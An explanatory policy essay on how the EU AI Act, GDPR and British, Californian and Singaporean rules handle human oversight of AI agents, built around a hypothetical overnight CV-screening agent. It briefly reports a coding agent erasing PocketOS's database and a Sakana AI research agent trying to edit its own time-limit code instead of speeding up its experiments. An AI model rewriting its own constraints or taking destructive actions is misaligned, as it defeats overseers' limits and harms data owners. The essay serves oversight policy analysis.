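The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, but its general definitions cover them, according to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*. Since August 2026, an agent that deals with people must usually make clear that it is an AI. The Act's human oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems.

The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose. One group of purposes, listed in Annex III, includes recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Another covers safety components of products such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that pays invoices, buys concert tickets or edits code would normally fall outside both groups, as would all five agents in the previous section. The Act would therefore require oversight of an agent that sorts CVs but not of the coding agent that erased PocketOS's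 database. This classification suits a law meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but it is a poor guide to which agents are dangerous to leave unattended.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", so a company can't avoid the high-risk category by adding a person (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). The draft treats agentic systems as a whole, so splitting a recruitment agent into harmless-looking parts doesn't avoid the category either (Arthur Cox, *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*). A general-purpose agent can also be high-risk unless its documentation consistently excludes high-risk uses (Hogan Lovells, *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI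 systems*).

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for safety components.

### Whether anyone has to watch

Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 14*, providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must design them so that people can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". The people in charge must be able to:

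- understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

The phrase about the period of use is better read as requiring that somebody be able to oversee the system while it runs, though it could also mean that somebody must oversee it the whole time. The sentence is about how the system is designed, and the abilities in the list apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's *Article 26*, which covers the organisations that use these systems, also leaves them free to organise their own staff for oversight.

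The legislators explicitly required people to act every time in only one case. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from this rule where it would be disproportionate. The rule doesn't require anyone to be present during the search, so the system could compare faces all night and leave its matches for two people to check in the morning.

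An organisation must still assign oversight of a high-risk system while it runs to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and the oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy. If the only overseer is asleep with her phone off during every run, the organisation would struggle to show that she could oversee the system effectively. Software that controls a city's water supply might well need somebody on duty around the clock. The Act could therefore require presence in some cases, but the organisation has to work out which ones.

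Part of the difficulty is that Article 14 includes control under "oversight". *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes the two, describing control as something people exercise beforehand or in real time. A stop button is a means of control, but Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly anyone must be able to press it. California's robotaxi rules give companies 30 seconds to answer an official's call. The Commission planned further guidelines on complying with the high-risk duties, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and it would be useful for them to include a response time.

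The Act's preamble also supports setting limits in advance. It calls for built-in constraints, where appropriate, that the system itself cannot override (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*). An absent principal can't rely on a limit that the agent can rewrite. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes an agent that tried to do this when Sakana AI, a software company, tested it on running scientific experiments. Some experiments exceeded the time limit, and the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

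### An agent that screens job applicants overnight

Suppose a call-centre company has 600 applicants and room to interview 40. At 11 p.m. its recruiter starts an agent that scores the CVs, and she goes to bed. By 3 a.m. the agent has invited 40 people and sent rejections to the other 560. From December 2027, the company's duties under Article 26 would look like this:

| Stage | What the company must do | What it can decide for itself |
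|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent overseer, and check that any data it controls are relevant and representative | Who oversees the agent, and how many people share the job |
| During the run | Monitor the agent as the instructions direct | Whether the overseer watches or is on call, unless the instructions specify this |
| After the run | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months, report serious incidents immediately, and suspend the agent if it appears to pose a risk covered by the Act | How often to review the agent's work |

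The company must also tell the applicants that it is using the system on them. If the system affects its own staff, the company must tell them and their representatives before it starts using it.

If the provider's instructions require a recruiter to supervise every run, the company has to comply, so the instructions in effect create a rule that someone must be present. A provider might include this requirement to shift blame to the customer, or leave it out because customers want to run the agent unattended. According to Data Protection Report, a company that builds its own CV-sifting agent takes on the provider's duties, so it would be writing its own instructions.

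Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally forbids decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that are based solely on automated processing. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then a rejected applicant can usually ask for a person to review the decision. Data protection authorities don't count a token review as human involvement.

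The 3 a.m. rejections are therefore legally risky today, more than a year before the AI Act's oversight duties begin. To fix this, the agent can score the CVs overnight and hold the rejections until the recruiter has decided on them.

Deciding on 560 rejections properly, at two minutes each, would take her almost 19 hours, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save. She could look closely at the 100 applicants nearest the cut-off, but the other 460 decisions would still be automated. The law requires her to pay real attention to the result, though not to watch the agent, and she has a strong incentive to skimp on that attention.

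Britain and California treat the same run differently. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows software to make most decisions of this kind without a person, as long as the company tells applicants and lets them contest the result and get a human to intervene. A British company could therefore send the rejections overnight and have a person step in later if an applicant asked. California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which existing users must follow from January 2027, apply only if software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A Californian company that properly involved its recruiter would fall outside those rules, while a European company that did the same would still be running a high-risk system.

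### Singapore's checkpoints

On 22 January 2026, Singapore published guidance specifically for AI agents. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as the first of its kind and as a best-practice guide, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it.

Singapore's framework asks organisations to choose suitable tasks for agents and limit their autonomy and their access to tools and data. It also asks them to define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required", according to the digital ministry's statement *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Organisations should also test agents, restrict them to approved services and train the people who use them. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* adds that they should divide responsibility clearly among their own teams and, through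 contracts, with outside suppliers. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a May 2026 update added case studies and advice on agents supplied by other companies.

A checkpoint suits an absent principal better than a duty to watch. The wholesaler's agent could pay her usual suppliers all night and hold only a payment to a new bank account for her approval. The framework covers agents used for any purpose, so a hosting company or a software firm could use it where the EU's oversight duties don't apply. But each organisation chooses its own checkpoints, so PocketOS would have had to realise that its agent could delete storage before requiring approval for deletions.

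### Arguments about what governments should require

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, which they define as agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. The developer of a less autonomous agent decides which functions it has and can block dangerous ones, such as sending data to outsiders, but an agent that writes new code can create functions that nobody thought to block. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit that would justify the risk. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and people found the error by comparing warning systems.

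This definition is flawed because it depends on the code an agent can write rather than on what the agent can damage or whether anyone is there. The paper's table of autonomy levels puts any agent that creates and runs code at the top, which would include a coding agent whose user approves every command. An agent whose only tool is a ready-made one for deleting storage would rank lower, yet it could still have wiped PocketOS's database. If "predefined constraints" includes an isolated workspace and a restricted token, the ban would still allow most useful coding agents, and the proposal becomes an argument for setting limits in advance. The missile alarm is a good reason to have people confirm a catastrophic, irreversible action, but it has little bearing on an agent that files invoices.

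Two of the same researchers later co-wrote *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which argues that long use of AI erodes the attention and skill that oversight needs. The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983, that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. It also warns that careless oversight could feed back into the training of later systems. It still favours supervision in real time, because tests can't cover everything an agent might do and people miss errors when they review only the output. It therefore recommends that developers build in deliberate pauses, and that employers rotate overseers and teach them to recognise fatigue.

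Some of their evidence is weak, such as a study of brain activity in people who write essays with a chatbot, which reveals little about a recruiter checking an agent's decisions. Rotation and pauses would probably help overseers catch more mistakes but would also make supervision more expensive. If overseers' performance declines this much, a reader could reasonably conclude that software should do more of the checking.

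Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that a more capable agent need not be more autonomous. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before each step, or let a simple calculator run all day unsupervised. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. The last column of the table applies those roles to a user who has gone to bed.

| Level | User's role | What the agent would do while she sleeps |
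|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who directs the work | Almost nothing |
| 2 | Collaborator, who shares it | Finish its own share, then wait |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives advice | Work until it needs her advice |
| 4 | Approver, who signs off consequential actions | Work until it needs her approval or gets stuck |
| 5 | Observer, who can only switch it off | Carry on |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" argues that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. It makes exceptions for closed test environments and for work so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse. An assistant's wrong answer had that effect for the Waymo car in Austin. The paper also proposes "autonomy certificates", with which an outside body would confirm the highest level at which an agent operates. The developer would have to renew the certificate when the agent gained new tools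 or moved to a new environment.

A certificate would describe the agent's design but not the user's behaviour. A level 4 agent whose user approves everything without reading it is a level 5 agent in practice. The proposal's definition of a user also includes other AI systems, so a level 4 certificate wouldn't guarantee that a human approved anything.

The paper's suggested test is also flawed because it measures competence, which the paper aimed to separate from autonomy. The test runs the agent alone, then adds human help until the agent succeeds at enough tasks, and sets the autonomy level by how much help the agent needed. An agent that never asks permission and pays a third of its invoices wrongly would fail alone, so it would receive a lower level than a careful agent that succeeds alone.

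Anthropic argued in February 2026 that it is too early for governments to require people to interact with agents in particular ways, such as by approving every action. Since experienced users tend to step in only when necessary, it expects such a rule to slow them down without clearly making anyone safer. It wants policymakers to ask "whether humans are in a position to effectively monitor and intervene". In a later experiment by the company, testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which strengthened the case against requiring approval for every action.

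But few people propose requiring approval for every action. Anthropic's argument doesn't apply to a narrow rule like the EU's two-person check, which covers only one kind of decision. Most of Anthropic's evidence also comes from software, which people can test by running it. Anthropic accepts that users may relax their supervision more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. A recruiter, for example, can't test whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well. Regulators would also find Anthropic's preferred standard very hard to enforce.

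### What a regulator can check

A police officer can look through a robotaxi's window and see whether anyone is in the driver's seat, but a software agent runs on a server while its user might be at her desk, on a train or asleep. Even the company that supplies the model often can't tell whether the user is present. Anthropic estimated that 73% of its customers' agent actions involved a human in some way, but treated the figure as an upper bound because its classifier sometimes detected a person where there was none. Anthropic also can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into a single run, or see whether somebody reviews the work later.

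*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting the code that runs it instead of watching it work. An inspector could cheaply check whether the code includes an approval step, but couldn't tell from the code whether the person approving is paying attention or whether another program is clicking "yes".

Records of each run reveal more about oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns companies that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight, and says they need a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a clear trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a Commission discussion site, goes further and argues that companies should document oversight of agents action by action. For the overnight screening, such a log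 could show that the recruiter barely reviewed the decisions. If she approved 560 rejections in nine minutes, she spent about a second on each. A log showing two minutes each would be much weaker evidence that she reviewed them carefully, because she could have been doing something else or using a simple script to space out the clicks.

Regulators could test the recruiter's attention by having the company add 20 invented applicants to the pile, all well qualified but wrongly marked for rejection, and counting how many she moves back into consideration. As long as she doesn't know which ones they are, the result would reflect how she normally works. The company would have to keep the invented applicants from taking real interview places. Webcams or eye tracking would measure attention continuously, but they would put every employee under surveillance and still wouldn't show that she understood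 what she was looking at.

Checking that a person is reachable is much easier than checking that they are watching, because an inspector can call the number at 3 a.m. and time the answer. Advance limits are easier still to check, because the inspector can ask a test copy of the agent to send a rejection without approval and see whether the software blocks it. Neither check requires a camera in the recruiter's home to show what they were looking at.

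Governments could also rely on liability and leave companies to decide how to supervise their agents. Cihon argues in *Chilling autonomy* that existing laws on liability, consumer protection and cybercrime can already push developers towards agents that people can oversee. A court can decide whether a company took reasonable care without a national rule on who must monitor the agent. But someone has to bring the case, and a job applicant rejected because an unattended agent misread her CV will probably never learn of the error.

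Liability can also fall on the wrong person. A log with the recruiter's name beside 560 approvals would make her easy to blame. Passi and Singh recommend that employers make someone responsible for oversight only if they also give that person the time, training and authority to do it. A regulator that asks for the log should also ask how many hours the company gave her to make those decisions.
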